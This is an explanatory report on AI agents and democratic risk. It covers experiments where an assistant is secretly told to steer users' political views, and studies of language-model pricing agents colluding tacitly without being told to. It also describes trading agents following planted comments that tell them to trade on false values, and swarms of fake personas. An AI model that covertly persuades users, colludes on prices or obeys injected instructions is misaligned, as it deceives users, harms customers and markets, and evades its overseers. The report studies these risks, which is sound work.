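A lack of opportunities to persuade does not fully explain the small effect. Among people who received at least one persuasive conversation because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open chat. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views did not change more. A passing remark about basic income in a conversation about rent seems to persuade only weakly, even when it fits naturally.

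People who used the steered assistant were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that steered users harder would probably lose more of them, and regular audits would be more likely to detect the steering.

Users sometimes bring up politics themselves, which gives a chatbot an opportunity to influence their views. Velez and colleagues cite an October 2026 NPR report about people asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterm elections. Such conversations are still a small part of chatbot use. According to Anthropic figures cited in the same study, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

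### Would a loved companion be more persuasive?

The experiment by Velez and colleagues closely resembles the takeover that Lazar and Cuéllar describe. In both, people get to know software, and then someone secretly gives it a political goal. The important difference is that the experiment used an assistant rather than a companion. Participants had used it for only four weeks and could abandon it without regret. They had also agreed to take part in a study and knew they might encounter persuasive messages.

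A companion probably has more opportunities than an ordinary assistant to influence its users' political views. Its users talk about their lives for longer, including the money troubles and resentments that politicians appeal to. If it can start conversations, it doesn't have to wait for users to raise a relevant subject. An attached user may also put up with behaviour that would make them stop using an ordinary assistant. The trial by Kirk and colleagues makes this more plausible, since people's distress at parting grew even while their enjoyment declined.

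A friend's passing remark might also carry more weight, but the evidence for this is weak. In the basic income experiment, the views of people who already trusted the assistant shifted by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the rest. Lazar and Cuéllar would predict a difference in this direction, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

There are also reasons to doubt that a companion would change its users' views much. Many people turn to a companion for comfort, and they may dislike it when the companion brings up taxes. Basic income was also an unusually easy subject on which to change people's minds. On a subject like abortion, where most people made up their minds long ago, a companion would need far more influence to have the same effect. Even if its remarks were three times as persuasive as the assistant's, eight weeks of covert steering would move people by about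 0.1 standard deviations, less than a third as much as one open conversation did.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the popular fear that an AI company could quietly swing opinion by adding a line to its assistant's instructions. It is weaker evidence about companions, but anyone who expects covert steering by a companion to work well now has to explain why it would be several times more effective than the assistant was. The more plausible danger is that a companion persuades users who enjoy discussing politics with it for hours, because AI has proved persuasive in long political conversations. It would take far fewer such users to cause harm if the aim were to radicalise a few people rather than to win an election.

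Researchers could test the social manipulation argument without grooming anyone. They could recruit people who already have a companion, tell them it may try to persuade them about one of several minor local issues, and explain everything afterwards. Half would hear the case from their own companion and half from an unfamiliar chatbot using the same words. Knowing about the study would make both groups warier, but the comparison would still be fair. If the companions were no more persuasive than the unfamiliar chatbot, the argument would be much weaker.

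### When persuasion helps

The same abilities can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than the open conversation in their own study produced. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their study of expert persuaders, cite research finding that talking to AI raised people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. They also suggest that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals.

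These benefits depend on accuracy, but in the 2025 study, the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the later contest with human experts, listeners felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

AI might also reduce polarisation, meaning the distance between opposing camps. In the open conversations about basic income, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view. Supporters moved towards opposition by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards support by 0.22, so the two sides ended up closer. This result follows from the design of the experiment, and a chatbot that agreed with everyone could push the sides apart. Chen and colleagues did not measure polarisation and list it as a concern for future research. A companion that regularly made the best case for the other side might benefit its users and their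 democracy, but companies that compete to make their companions agreeable have little reason to build one.

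## How financial agents work and how they could destabilise markets

An AI companion usually has to influence someone before it can do political harm, whereas a financial agent can do harm just by moving money. A bad purchase by one agent hurts one household, but a market is in danger only if many agents make similar mistakes at about the same time. Experiments show that this can happen, although in some tests agents traded more sensibly than people.

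### The main kinds of financial agent

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* divides shopping and payment agents into two kinds. Some buy things like flights or groceries for a person, in amounts that suit an ordinary card. Others pay another program for a digital service such as computing time, usually well under a dollar at a time.

Household finance agents manage a family's money, for example by moving its savings to a better account. In 2025, Quick and colleagues found that these agents were generally less advanced than those banks were building for their own work. The banks' agents watch for fraud and cyberattacks or gather data for staff. A more advanced agent might decide when conditions require a change to a credit-scoring model, then oversee the change.

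Trading agents buy and sell assets. Gong describes them as having four layers: the first gathers prices and news, the second reasons about them, the third forms a strategy, and the fourth places orders within set limits. Gong expects firms to use such agents mostly under supervision in the near term, as assistants, monitors and tightly restricted order-placing programs.

Trading agents affect prices most directly, but household agents could cause a bank run if they all moved savings at once. Suppose 100,000 customers of one bank each keep $12,000 there, and their agents all withdraw it in response to the same rumour. The bank would lose $1.2 billion in deposits within hours, perhaps before its managers had heard the rumour.

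### One purchase from instruction to dispute

Ana asks her agent to buy a bicycle for her nephew for no more than $300, before his birthday on the 20th, and goes to work. She has not said whether a second-hand bicycle would do or whether the $300 includes delivery.

The agent turns the instruction into a mandate for Ana to approve. AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work* explains that in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, an "open" mandate records her limits, and a "closed" one later ties her approval to the exact basket and payment. (AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, brings together companies that develop standards for agents.) A mandate protects Ana only on the points it covers. If it records the price and date but not the size, the agent can buy a bicycle that is far too big without violating the mandate.

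Next, Ana's agent has to get into the shop's website, but many websites show visitors a puzzle designed to keep programs out. The agent can instead sign its requests, so the shop can look it up in a registry. According to Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce*, the card networks put an agent through a security review before listing it. But the signature is still valid if a criminal has tricked the agent.

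The agent then compares offers and picks a seller. It may choose badly, or a seller may know how to exploit its habits.

The agent pays with a token, a limited substitute for Ana's card number that is much less useful to a thief. The payment can still go wrong even if the agent makes no mistakes. AAIF cites research from July 2026 that found 33 weaknesses in the protocols of three agent shopping platforms. Attackers could exploit them whichever model ran the agent, because the fault lay in how the systems checked messages.

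If Ana pays by card, the money reaches the shop in the usual way. Some agents pay in *stablecoins*, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A stablecoin payment normally involves no card company that could reverse it.

Suppose the bicycle Ana's agent ordered is too big. Ana says she never wanted that size, and the shop replies that her agent chose it. The mandate and the receipt would help settle the dispute, but Visa admits that the rules on evidence and deadlines are designed for a person placing one clear order. When agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, there is no established way to undo a payment that went wrong. American Express has promised to cover eligible customers for errors by registered agents, but who should bear such losses in general remains legally unsettled.

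### Payment protocols in late 2026

No single protocol covers a whole purchase on any website. The main ones do different jobs, with some overlap.

| Protocol | Main developers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and Shopify | Lets an agent read a shop's catalogue and go through its buying process |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | Supplies shops' product information to ChatGPT |
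| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Records the user's limits and approval in signed mandates |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard and Google | Lets shops and card issuers check that approval for themselves |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa and Cloudflare | Identifies an agent to an ordinary website and shows whether it is browsing or paying |
| x402 | Coinbase and Cloudflare | Lets a program pay for a web service in stablecoins as it requests it |
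| Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | Stripe and Tempo | Does the same with cards, wallets or stablecoins, and handles continuing use |

These standards are still changing. OpenAI let Americans buy products inside ChatGPT from September 2025, then withdrew the feature in March 2026. ChatGPT now helps people choose a product and sends them to the shop's website or app to pay. The card networks and Stripe have each built their own token for agents, and none of these tokens works across all the networks.

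Payments between programs are also still tiny. Visa counted 110 million transactions in x402's first eleven months, worth about $15 million in total. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply about 14 cents. Sums this small do not threaten financial stability, so the main danger for now would have to come from trading.

### The arithmetic of correlated orders

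Suppose 1,000 traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share. Purchases and sales mostly cancel out. If a purchase counts as +1 and a sale as −1, each order has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent orders add up to 1,000. The standard deviation of the total is therefore √1,000, or about 32 shares, an imbalance that other investors can easily absorb.

Now suppose the traders tend to make the same choice. Correlation measures how strongly, from 0 for unrelated choices to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is the correlation between any two of N traders, then:

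variance of the total order = N + N(N − 1)ρ

For 1,000 traders and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1,000 + 1,000 × 999 × 0.3 = 300,700. The standard deviation is about 548 shares, 17 times as large as when the traders were independent. The 1,000 traders are only as diverse as about three independent ones.

Even a weak correlation matters in a large group because there are so many pairs of traders. A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 105 shares, more than three times the figure for independent traders. Doubling the number of traders to 2,000 would raise the standard deviation only from 32 to 45 shares if they traded independently, but with a correlation of 0.3 it would double to about 1,096.

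*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls the part of the risk that never averages out a "floor". Its effect on prices depends on how many other investors will take the other side of the trade. In a heavily traded market, 548 shares might still make little difference.

### Whether language models make the same trades

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the price, its recent trend, its volatility and analysts' opinions. Traders should agree to some extent, since they should all buy an asset that is clearly underpriced. The researchers therefore removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value, and compared what remained.

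The remaining behaviour was strongly correlated across models. Averaging more models could not reduce its variance below about half that of a single model, which implies a correlation close to 0.5. More capable models also behaved more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so the concentration index could miss much of this risk. However, the 21 pairs came from only seven models. The researchers also averaged five answers per scenario, which reduces random variation, so individual orders would probably be less alike.

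Agents can crowd together without seeing one another's choices. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied this in the Minority Game, where players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. Imagine a large crowd of weaker models that leans towards side A, each choosing it 60% of the time. A stronger model notices the lean and picks B 80% of the time. Each weak model adds an average of 0.2 votes to A's lead and each strong one takes away 0.6. If f is the share of strong models, the two effects balance when:

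0.2(1 − f) = 0.6f, so f = 0.25

Once more than a quarter of the players use the stronger model, B becomes the crowded side and the stronger model loses.

In a pilot with 11 agents, a single copy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small, uncertain advantage over the weaker Flash-Lite version. Two or three copies had no advantage, and six did worse than the weaker agents. Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number to help it choose differently from the others, but few choices followed the number and the advantage did not return. The pilot is too small to show how many copies would eliminate the advantage in a real market, but it illustrates why traders might all buy the best model even though each purchase makes it less valuable.

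Evidence also comes from agents trading real money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analysed two systems that their own laboratory had built. In the earlier one, 3,505 user-funded agents, all running on the same Qwen model, traded 12 highly speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. The agents' holdings also became more similar over the three weeks.

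Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", which they defined as at least ten agents selling within ten minutes. The count is less alarming than it sounds, because the system recorded about 300,000 transactions, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so ten sellers may not have been unusual. Nearly 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling.

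Their later system, which used mostly imaginary money, showed that correlated trading can come from the scaffolding around the models. Each agent saw a short list that included the three assets with the largest recent gains. Agents bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which narrowly missed the list. Replacing half the models with a competitor's would not remove this effect if all the agents still saw the same list.

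Outside these experiments, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research which found that orders for shares in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. That would fit with many people relying on the same models, but other things in the market also changed at the time. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading live. It also found none that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market, which is the evidence supervisors most need.

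### Tacit collusion

Similar agents can also harm customers by keeping prices high. In tacit collusion, sellers don't need to communicate. Each avoids undercutting the others because it expects them to cut their prices too.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets with only a few sellers. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid a price war, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in apparently harmless wording in their instructions had a large effect on prices, so a company might encourage collusion by accident. The models behaved similarly in auctions.

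Earlier pricing programs could also learn to collude, but they often needed long training, and competitors could exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes in its summary of this research that language models avoid both obstacles.

Collusion may be much weaker between agents that differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents told to value future profits settled on a price of $1.80. When one was instead told to consider only immediate profit, the average price over ten runs fell to $1.62. Real sellers differ in costs, data and patience, so simulations with identical agents probably exaggerate the problem. Two companies that buy the same pricing agent and keep its default instructions would be closer to those simulations.

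High prices move money from customers to sellers, but they don't cause a market to crash. In a financial market, collusion between agents that quote prices would make every trade more expensive.

### How sellers and fraudsters can exploit agents

Sellers can exploit an agent's biases without lying to it. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. Even the model that spread its choices most evenly took the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. In such a market, Ana's agent would buy her bicycle from the shop whose software responded fastest, even if another shop had a better one. These were 2025 models, and a provider could reduce the bias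 by making its agent wait for several offers.

Fraudsters can also plant false information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that models copied analysts' ratings placed in their instructions. It also describes an experiment in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The program learned to use the posts to mislead another trader that followed market mood, and increased its profit by about 50%.

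Ross and colleagues tested what happens when false information reaches every agent at once. Their simulated market mixed random traders and language models in varying proportions, and the true value of the asset they traded jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Normally, the price stayed closer to the true value when more language models traded. When they replaced all the random traders, the price settled within about $1.30 to $2.10 of the true value.

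The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the information about the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model tested, did worst, with only 42% of its orders pushing the price in the right direction. With ordinary mixed commentary, all the models' orders had done so.

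The test was severe because the comments all contained instructions to trade on the lower value, and the agents could not check them against a company's accounts. Real news is rarely so consistent. But the experiment shows that the same agreement between agents can steady a market or distort it, depending on whether what they read is true.

### Speed and borrowed money

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, conventional trading programs briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of American shares. Language model agents are much slower than these programs, which can trade in a fraction of a second. The agents in the earlier system of Barton and colleagues acted about once every five minutes. But language model agents are still faster than their principals. In the busiest minute on 1 March, the agents made 441 purchases, and a principal who checked their account at lunchtime could have missed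 the whole episode.

Borrowing makes speed more dangerous. A trader who borrows to make a larger bet can gain or lose more, and the exchange closes the position if losses grow too large. In the later system, the median agent traded with five times its stake whether the market was calm or turbulent. The system forcibly closed 0.7% of positions opened in the calmest conditions and 4.3% of those opened in the most turbulent. A real exchange would have stepped in sooner. These trades were mostly imaginary and could not move prices. In a real market, forced sales push prices down, which can trigger more forced sales.

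The cryptocurrency exchange Binance opened its platform to such agents in August 2026. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, notes that agents such as ChatGPT and Claude can trade on users' accounts without built-in loss limits. Users can put money in a separate sub-account and set limits there, but they have to do this themselves.

### Common suppliers and the Binance theft

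An update from a common supplier could change overnight how thousands of agents trade. If a popular model stopped working during a crisis, agents that normally buy when prices fall could stop buying just when sellers needed them. Of the 91 active agents counted in Barton and colleagues' later system, 86 used the same Qwen model, even though the platform offered others.

A tool shared across a company can also give attackers a way in. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the company's incident report, the attack began in June. An engineer downloaded an infected developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.

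In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of fake interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers, and within four minutes emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied it.

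Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was that the victim had AI. He thought the other steps, including the fake recruiter and the reused passwords, needed no AI model. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, blamed AI more broadly, saying it was "just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Security experts also believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, according to Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists* (2026). The headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the hack to staff who let AI write their software.

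These explanations concern different uses of AI, and more than one could be true. Segal's best fits the sequence of events, but it leaves open whether the attackers could have reached the two developers without the AI tool. If they could, the tool only saved them time. In either case, no AI agent decided to send the money. The theft is therefore good evidence that companies should restrict what their internal AI tools can access, but not of how trading agents behave.

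### People herd too, and agents may be calmer

When Binance allowed withdrawals again, customers took out $5.2 billion more in 46 hours than they deposited, according to *바이낸스, 도난 토큰 98% 메웠지만…* (채, 2026), a Korean news report. Some had been waiting to use their money, and others were presumably afraid. Investors rushed to pull out their money long before there were agents, so a fair assessment of agents would compare them with human investors.

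In 2025, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a classic experiment on herding, using language models in place of the original finance professionals. Each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value and also sees what earlier traders did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their own clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the people. Cascades, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the crowd, appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the people's.

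The models herded more when Hansen and Lee told them to maximise profit. They began to follow the crowd when this was profitable, but they also followed it more often when this lost money. Investment firms would presumably give their agents similar instructions, so the most reassuring figures may not apply to those agents.

The experiment also tests only whether agents copy others. Agents that ignore one another can still all sell at once if they interpret the same news in the same way, so the experiment's reassuring result is consistent with the strong correlations that Ross and colleagues found.

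Studies disagree on whether AI agents create bubbles, in which prices rise far above what an asset is worth. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) placed models in a type of laboratory market where people regularly create bubbles, and the models mostly traded close to the asset's true value. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread from agent to agent until it produced bubbles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also found that agents had human-like biases that led to bubbles, but that changing their instructions could make the market steadier.

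Differences in instructions may explain some of the disagreement. In Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), models kept closely to the strategy they were given, whether that was looking for undervalued shares or following the trend. A simulated market full of trend-followers will be unstable whether the traders are models or people. Models may also recognise a famous experiment from their training data and give the textbook answer, which they could not do in a new kind of crisis.

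Simulations can identify conditions that make trouble more likely, such as identical instructions or a single source of news, but they cannot show how likely a real crash is. Ross and colleagues simulated one asset, whose true value they set themselves, while real markets have many connected assets and traders who adapt. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) states that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

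Stock markets also have defences that most simulations leave out. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and they close for the day if it falls 20%. These *circuit breakers* give people time to check a rumour or switch off a faulty agent. They work less well if the agents read the same false story during the pause and resume selling afterwards. Thousands of people have already given language models real money to trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, which run day and night without a shared circuit breaker.

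## Linking agent deployments to democratic harms and benefits

When a thousand trading agents buy the same token, or a chatbot changes someone's mind about basic income, democracy suffers only if several other things then happen. For most kinds of agent, nobody has checked whether they would. Lazar and Cuéllar asked researchers to map the democratic risks of agents but did not explain how. A simple table can serve as the map if it separates what researchers have observed from what they only suspect.

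### How to make a risk map

Each row of the map covers one deployment, meaning a product in particular hands with particular permissions. If a company sells its companion app to a political party, the map needs a new row. A row has six entries:

1. who controls the agent
2. the mechanism, written out step by step from the agent to the harm
3. the democratic value affected
4. the strength of the evidence for each step
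5. the sign that would change the assessment
6. who could act

Researchers should take the most care with the evidence for each step between a deployment and its democratic harm or benefit. From strongest to weakest, a step can be observed in ordinary use, tested in an experiment, inferred from a correlation, simulated, or only argued. They should grade each step separately, because one well-tested step can make the whole chain seem proven. As with the indicator thresholds, they should write down in advance which signs would make them raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

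The table fills in the entries for two deployments, side by side.

| | Companion bought by a political actor | Agents that trade or manage savings |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The new owner | Many firms and households, often using the same few models |
| Mechanism | The owner steers users secretly, or invites them to discuss politics; some change their vote | Agents sell or withdraw money together; a banking crisis follows; voters turn to parties that weaken democracy |
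| Value affected | Cognitive autonomy | A people's ability to govern itself |
| Strength of evidence | Persuasion by unfamiliar chatbots: tested. Secret steering by an assistant: tested, with a tiny effect. Steering by a companion, and any effect on votes: argued | Agents trading alike: observed in a small cryptocurrency market. Agents causing a banking crisis: argued. Political effects of crises: correlated, with one natural experiment |
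| Sign that would change the assessment | A trial with people's own companions; an audit that finds steering after a sale | Supervisors find different firms' agents selling together in a major market, or speeding up a bank run |
| Who could act | Competition authorities before the sale; election regulators and auditors after it | Central banks, financial supervisors, exchanges |

A claimed benefit should get a row too, with the same demand for a mechanism and evidence.

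### A companion with 10 million voters

Suppose a political actor buys a companion with 10 million users who vote, and wants them to support a ballot proposal. Velez and colleagues provide the best figures for a rough estimate. They treated answers to their question about a basic income of $1,500 a month as votes in an imaginary referendum, and found that eight weeks of covert steering produced a shift of 1 percentage point. For the companion, that would mean:

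10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 votes

An effect of this size could decide a close election. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 160,000 votes to a gain of 370,000, including no effect.

The new owner could instead have the companion openly invite users to discuss the proposal. In the experiment, one open conversation produced a shift of 21 points, but many users would decline the invitation. If 2% accepted, which is purely an assumption, the result would be:

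10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.21 = 42,000 votes

The confidence interval for this effect is much narrower in relative terms, at 33,800 to 49,800 votes. The main uncertainty is the take-up rate. If more than about 4.8% of users accepted, open persuasion would win more votes than the central estimate for covert steering.

Both totals are probably too high. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view, whereas the companion's new owner would push everyone in the same direction. If half the users already supported the proposal, they would have no vote to switch, and both totals would halve. The 21-point shift also comes from a survey taken straight after the conversation. If the shift faded as quickly as in the British persuasion trials, the 42,000 votes would shrink to between 15,000 and 18,000 within a month.

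Covert steering might work better just before a vote. In the 24 hours before the final survey, about a quarter of participants had a conversation that gave the assistant an opening to bring up basic income, and among them the steering had nearly three times its overall effect. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this difference as causal, because participants' own behaviour determined who was in the group. They changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a determined owner could train the model to be more persuasive.

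The experiment measured attitudes and nobody in it voted, so even a precise estimate of changed attitudes would not be an estimate of votes. Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against the proposal, although a neutral person might well not vote. In a real campaign, people would also hear from the other side.

In petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the correlation between the effect on people's support for a petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation style. The true correlation could be higher, since 15 is a small sample. Still, estimates of votes based on changes in attitudes could be too high or too low. For example, a companion might change few people's minds but get many existing supporters to vote.

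### From a market crash to an election

The path from financial agents to democratic harm is longer, and nobody has tested its crucial link, that language model agents would cause or deepen a banking crisis. The usual aftermath of a banking crisis is much better documented.

*The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) examined more than 800 elections in 20 advanced democracies between 1870 and 2014, along with more than 100 financial crises. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, the far-right vote rose by about a third on average, for example from 6% to 8%. The far left did not gain as much. Government majorities shrank, and the number of general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations more than doubled. Most of these effects had disappeared after ten years.

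Ordinary recessions did not have the same consequences, and neither did severe slumps without a financial crash. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may see a financial crisis as the inexcusable product of policy failure and favouritism, and may resent bailouts. If so, an accident's political effect depends on its type. A plunge in share prices that soon reverses, like the flash crash of 2010, is not a banking crisis, and this research gives no reason to expect it to change an election. A bank run accelerated by household agents would fit the pattern better, especially if taxpayers then had to rescue the bank.

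A natural experiment in Hungary supports the idea that the crises caused the change in votes, which historical averages alone can't prove. Many Hungarian households had borrowed in foreign currencies, so their debts jumped when Hungary's currency unexpectedly fell. Gyöngyösi and Verner (2019), in *Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Political Extremism*, compared areas with many such loans to areas with few. An unexpected rise of 10 percentage points in debt relative to income added 3 points to the vote share of Jobbik, a far-right party. This accounted for about a fifth of the far right's gains. The final version, *Financial Crisis, Creditor‐Debtor Conflict, and Populism* (2022), reports that the far right had proposed aggressive debt relief and that debtors rewarded it.

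In Hungary, the political damage came through household debt, which is a reason to watch agents that borrow on behalf of families at least as closely as agents that trade shares.

### Inequality and private power

Agents might also weaken democracy by increasing inequality, either through a crisis or by replacing workers. The best-known recent evidence that inequality endangers democracy is *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024). Rau and Stokes identified 23 periods of democratic erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020. Democratic erosion occurs when elected leaders weaken both the institutions that check them, such as courts, and the ability of voters and the press to hold them to account.

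Rau and Stokes measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it. Their simplest model predicts a 4% risk that democracy is eroding in a given year in a country as equal as Sweden (26.4). The risk is 8.4% for a country as unequal as the United States (38.4) and 31% for South Africa. Each extra Gini point multiplies the odds of erosion by about 1.07, so if agents raised the American figure by one point, the predicted risk would increase from 8.4% to about 8.9%. Even if inequality causes erosion, agents would have to change the distribution of income a great deal to affect the risk much.

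Whether the link is causal remains disputed. Ansell and Samuels (2018) found no clear evidence that inequality harms the quality of democracy. Turkey's democracy, for example, declined without any apparent change in inequality. Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon (2025), in *Inequality, income, and democracy in perspective*, describe earlier results as "mixed and inconsistent". A blog review, *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, objects that Rau and Stokes found only a correlation and that their main analysis accounted for few other factors.

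Rau and Stokes find that the link between inequality and democratic backsliding persists when they compare each country with itself over time. This rules out explanations based on lasting differences between countries, but not those based on changes within a country, such as the collapse of a major industry, which could increase both inequality and public anger. *Rising Wealth Inequality and Democratic Backsliding across U.S. States* reports a similar pattern within American states, with the same limitation. Studies may also disagree partly because they measure different things. Rau and Stokes looked for leaders who grab power, while others measured the general level or quality of democracy. Inequality is best listed in the map as a plausible risk factor supported by correlational evidence.

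Lazar and Cuéllar also fear the growing wealth of the companies that sell agents. They note that American wages and salaries exceed $12.5 trillion a year, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. They think that agents able to take over many jobs could "easily double or triple" this revenue. That may happen, but "easily" is too strong, because to double their revenue from American wages alone, the five companies would have to capture about a sixth of all the pay in the country, and to triple it about a third.

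Wealth also doesn't reliably buy elections. In the 2026 midterms, the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American campaigns. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that in competitive races, most of this money backed losers. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two main AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against a single primary candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's state legislature. Bores lost, though the spending may not have been the reason. It could still make other legislators hesitate to propose such a bill, and that influence would not show up in election results.

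### Surveillance, cyberattacks, obedient officials and false crowds

Lazar and Cuéllar describe several other harms that a full map should include. A government could use agents to search camera footage, messages and payment records for people who seem disloyal, and then act against them. East Germany's secret police needed a huge staff for this work. The last column of the map is hard to fill in for this harm because the government that would normally enforce the rules is the one breaking them.

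Agents could also help criminals or foreign states attack voting systems and the networks people use to communicate privately. Agents might help defenders even more, but local governments that never update their software would benefit little.

The obedience of AI agents is a further danger. A human official can refuse an unlawful order, delay it or tell a journalist, but a leader whose agents carried out every instruction would face no such resistance. The same agents could also make public services faster and expose favouritism, so the outcome would depend heavily on who gave the orders and who could inspect the results.

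Agents can also imitate a crowd. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how one operator could run thousands of invented people online, each with its own style and habits. If one operator posts on a local forum as 200 neighbours who oppose a new tram line, Ana may conclude that the town is against it. Older detection software looks for accounts that behave alike, so varied personas could escape it. These swarms could also harass a politician or journalist until she withdrew from public life. Even unsuccessful swarms could make people suspect that the strangers they talk to online are fake.

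There is little evidence that such operations change opinions. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human labour and clumsy messages limited that campaign, and that language models remove these limits. They may be right about the messages, but a swarm would still have to find an audience for them.

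In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to create seven fake reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. Real outlets published some of this work, according to a researcher quoted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The operation was small and directed by humans, far from an autonomous swarm, but it shows that fake reporters can get past editors.

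### Platform agents and agent advocates

An agent can also affect democracy while doing its ordinary job, depending on whose interests it serves. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes *platform agents*, which belong to the companies that supply them and follow those companies' business interests, from *agent advocates*, which are controlled by their users and act only for them. An agent advocate might run on the user's own computer or on an encrypted private server.

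If Ana asks a platform's agent to find her a bicycle, it may favour shops that pay the platform, and she won't see the offers it passed over. If she also relies on the agent for news, the platform can influence what she reads and how the agent summarises it. The platform can also enforce its own rules in advance by having the agent refuse to do something legal. Switching to a rival agent would be difficult because it would lack the years of knowledge this one has about her.

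Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to dominate by default, because the big platforms already have the users and data, and newer AI companies want to become platforms themselves. An agent advocate could weaken the platforms' hold by comparing shops across the web, or by combining several social media feeds without handing over the user's data.

Kapoor and colleagues want open models and affordable computing power that the platforms don't control, so that advocates can succeed. They also want competition rules that stop platforms from shutting out other companies' agents, and technical standards that let agents work together. Agents would carry credentials, and clearing houses would check their transactions for fraud and collusion.

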